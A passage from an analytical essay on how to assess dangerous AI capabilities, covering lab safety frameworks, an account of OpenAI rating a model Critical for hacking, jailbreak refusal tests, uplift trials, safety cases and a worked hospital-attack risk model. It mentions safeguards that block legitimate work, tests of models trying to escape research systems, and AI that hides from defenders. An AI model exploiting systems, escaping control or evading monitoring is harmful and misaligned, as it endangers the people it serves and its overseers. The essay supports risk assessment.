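The frameworks also differ in which capabilities they cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, whereas Google DeepMind and the EU Code both cover manipulation. OpenAI therefore has no threshold for persuasion, one of the areas where the evidence of superhuman performance is clearest. OpenAI also closely tracks only capabilities that can be measured. This is practical, but a capability may be hard to measure because experts don't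 understand it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and points out that AI might make human hackers far more dangerous before it automates their work. It describes the Critical threshold as extremely high. Less than a year and a half after the framework came out, OpenAI announced that a model had reached that threshold.

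OpenAI has since suggested a more general measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

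perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word of a text *N* words long. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity can be measured without expert graders, but it doesn't measure which harmful tasks a model can do. It also can't fall below a certain level, because part of any text is unpredictable. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures.

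### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model before it knew whether the model had Critical hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, when Astra was still unreleased, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and continued testing. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

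The evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on a set of V8 and Chrome flaws from the same months, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer flaws could therefore still be used to measure differences between the models after the perfect score on ExploitBench left no room for improvement.

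The most important evidence came from tests led by experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that could run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user account to full control. Attacks like these either work or fail, so an assessor can grade them without understanding the model's reasoning.

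The rating still required judgement. One condition is success against "many" critical systems, but OpenAI publicly described only one browser and one operating system. Irregular had also seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The framework allows OpenAI to weigh all the evidence together, but outsiders can't check how it did so. AISI's later tests supported the rating.

The Critical rating also doesn't establish that Astra is better than the best humans. For years, human teams at the hacking contest Pwn2Own have demonstrated working attacks on browsers and operating systems. Astra adds the ability to do such work without a person guiding each step, so an attacker could run many copies.

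The framework called for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) appeared on 18 August.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, which was also a response to the Hugging Face break-in. The company held back a large training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

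OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient before releasing Astra on 3 September. It limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

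### Checking outcomes instead of answers

Open-ended tests give a system a goal and check whether it reaches it. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security professionals. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. Mozilla's classification is useful evidence because Mozilla had no reason to exaggerate flaws in its own product.

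But the number 81 doesn't show how many flaws the model missed, or how many a human team would have found with the same budget. Open-ended tests also work only when the outcome is safe to produce. A tester can break into a replica of a company's network, but can't release a disease to see whether it spreads.

### Extrapolating with a safety margin

An assessor can also act on a trend before a model reaches the threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. By December OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a model as High in February, so it had about two months' warning from the trend.

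Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert *H* hours. The next assessment is *t* months away, the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, and better elicitation could multiply the measured length by *e*. The assessor should then act when the measured length reaches

*H* / (*e* × 2^(*t*/*d*)).

If *H* is 40 hours, *t* is 6 months, *e* is 2 and the doubling time is 8 months, the assessor would act at about 12 hours. With AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, the figure is about 8 hours. The EU Code requires similar margins to allow for later improvements and for abilities that the tests did not reveal.

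Extrapolating from earlier scores works only if ability grows fairly smoothly. On Zero Energy, a trend line through earlier scores would have stayed at zero until the Astra models scored 100%.

### Trials and incident records

Assessors can run an uplift trial, such as the one with novices in a laboratory, without understanding how the AI helped, so in principle the method still works when the capability is beyond every expert. If specialists with AI repeatedly did something that no equally good specialist could do without it, that would be direct evidence that AI raises the limit of what specialists can do.

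The difficulty is finding enough specialists. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual standard of significance, a trial needs about

*n* = 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

people in each group. Few fields have 860 world-leading specialists, let alone 860 with several weeks to spare. A small trial can detect only very large effects, and by the time anyone publishes the results, newer models are available.

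Incident records are evidence of what real attackers do, but they reveal little about an attack that has never happened. If attacks occur at random at a constant rate and none has happened in *t* years, the rate could be as high as 3/*t* a year (with 95% confidence). GPT-6 Astra had been available for about three months at the start of December. Even if no attacks were recorded in that time, the rate could be as high as 12 a year, and investigators might have missed some attacks.

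Bollinger and colleagues recommend independent monitoring of public traces, such as AI conversations that users have posted. They think the most reliable place to look is the network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. Monitoring that traffic would miss attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Limits that hold for any attacker

A system can do at least as much as it does in tests. Only a limit from physics, mathematics or cryptography can show that no system could do more.

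In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one binary digit of information uses at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of energy at room temperature. If an attacker tries every possible 256-digit binary key, and the computer erases just one digit per key, the search would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. That is over a trillion times as much energy as the Sun will give off in its lifetime, so greater intelligence can't make this search feasible.

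An attacker might still avoid the search by using a mathematical shortcut or a stolen key, and the calculation doesn't cover a computer that works without erasing information. A limit like this lets an assessor rule out one method of attack, but not others.

### Making the developer prove safety

In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required companies to produce a safety case for each offshore platform, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the platform was acceptably safe. Companies had to show that a platform was safe, instead of inspectors having to find the danger first. The same approach is attractive for AI capabilities that nobody can measure well, because uncertainty then counts against releasing the model.

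OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. The developer of a weak model can argue that it is unable to cause serious harm. For a model like Astra, the developer has to argue that the safeguards would hold. Testers can partly check this without understanding everything the model can do. For example, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems.

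A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Someone reviewing an AI system could make a similar mistake by assuming that an attack is impossible because no human has managed it. Independent reviewers would help if they were free to reject the safety case.

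### How seriously should we take an attack nobody has shown?

The main argument for acting early is that replacing vulnerable systems can take longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to replace its old systems, and open-weight models catch up in four to seven. If the hospital waits until someone demonstrates an attack using the best closed model, it will be exposed for five to eight months. Nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy also shows that even specialist testers can be badly wrong about how much time they have.

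The opposing argument is that a possible attack may still be very unlikely. Suppose a £1 million precaution would halve the damage from a £10 billion attack. It is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 0.02%. But nobody can reliably tell a 0.02% chance from a 0.002% chance when the attack has never happened. If the imagined damage is large enough, this calculation can justify almost any precaution and divert money from preventing the frauds and break-ins that happen every day.

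British intelligence first underestimated Iraq's weapons capabilities and later overestimated them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was more advanced than analysts had thought. The Butler review of 2004 concluded that later assessments had partly overreacted to such errors, and that worst-case estimates risked becoming the accepted view without their caveats. Iraq had no stockpiles of the weapons that helped to justify the 2003 invasion.

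Precautions can also weaken defenders. Infobae reports that OpenAI's tighter restrictions make the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes misuse of company-hosted models as relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered first and the company could then withdraw the model. This is a good argument about fraud and ordinary hacking, but it is much weaker if the first misuse could be catastrophic or if someone steals the model.

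Both sides should be able to agree on resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour. Tested backups help a hospital recover from an attack by a novice, an expert or an AI system, and from a fire. The assessor needs more specific evidence to justify measures that would be wasted if the attack never came. An attack deserves a lot of weight if every step has worked somewhere, even if nobody has yet combined the steps. It deserves less if it depends on a step nobody has managed, unless the damage would be irreversible and the defence would take years to build.

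### A worked assessment

Suppose a group of regional hospitals wants to know how likely a criminal gang is to disable its main computer systems in 2027. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra that year. The numbers below are invented, but a real assessment could have the same structure.

| Factor | Before | With an Astra-level open model | With the model and better defences |
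|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity: times a year that gangs get a foothold in the network | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Intent: share of footholds that a gang decides to pursue | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Capability: share of those in which the gang could reach the main systems if nobody intervened | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Defence: share of those that the hospitals fail to stop | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Expected successful attacks a year | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.056 |

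Each total is the product of the four numbers above it. The assessor can be fairly confident about the basic motive, because gangs already attack hospitals for money. In June 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, led the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. AI can raise the second number without making anyone more malicious, because a gang that used to ignore most footholds for lack of staff can now pursue them.

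In this example, successful attacks rise sevenfold. Greater capability accounts for a factor of only 1.75, and the rest comes from gangs pursuing four times as many footholds. Most of the increase therefore depends on AI being cheap, and none of it requires AI to exceed the best human hackers. The better defences, such as faster security updates and staff who watch the network at night, remove most of the increase.

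A system that surpassed every human at finding a route would raise the capability figure to at most 100%, which, with the better defences, would increase the expected number of attacks a year from 0.056 to 0.08. An AI system that was also good at hiding would be a bigger problem. If it raised the share of attacks that the hospitals fail to stop from 20% to 60%, the expected number would triple from 0.056 to about 0.17.

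The assessor has the least evidence about that last possibility. Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would still have to get into the network and "avoid or outpace" its defenders, and Zero Energy tested neither. The most useful next test for these hospitals would put the model against a security team that is actively monitoring the network.
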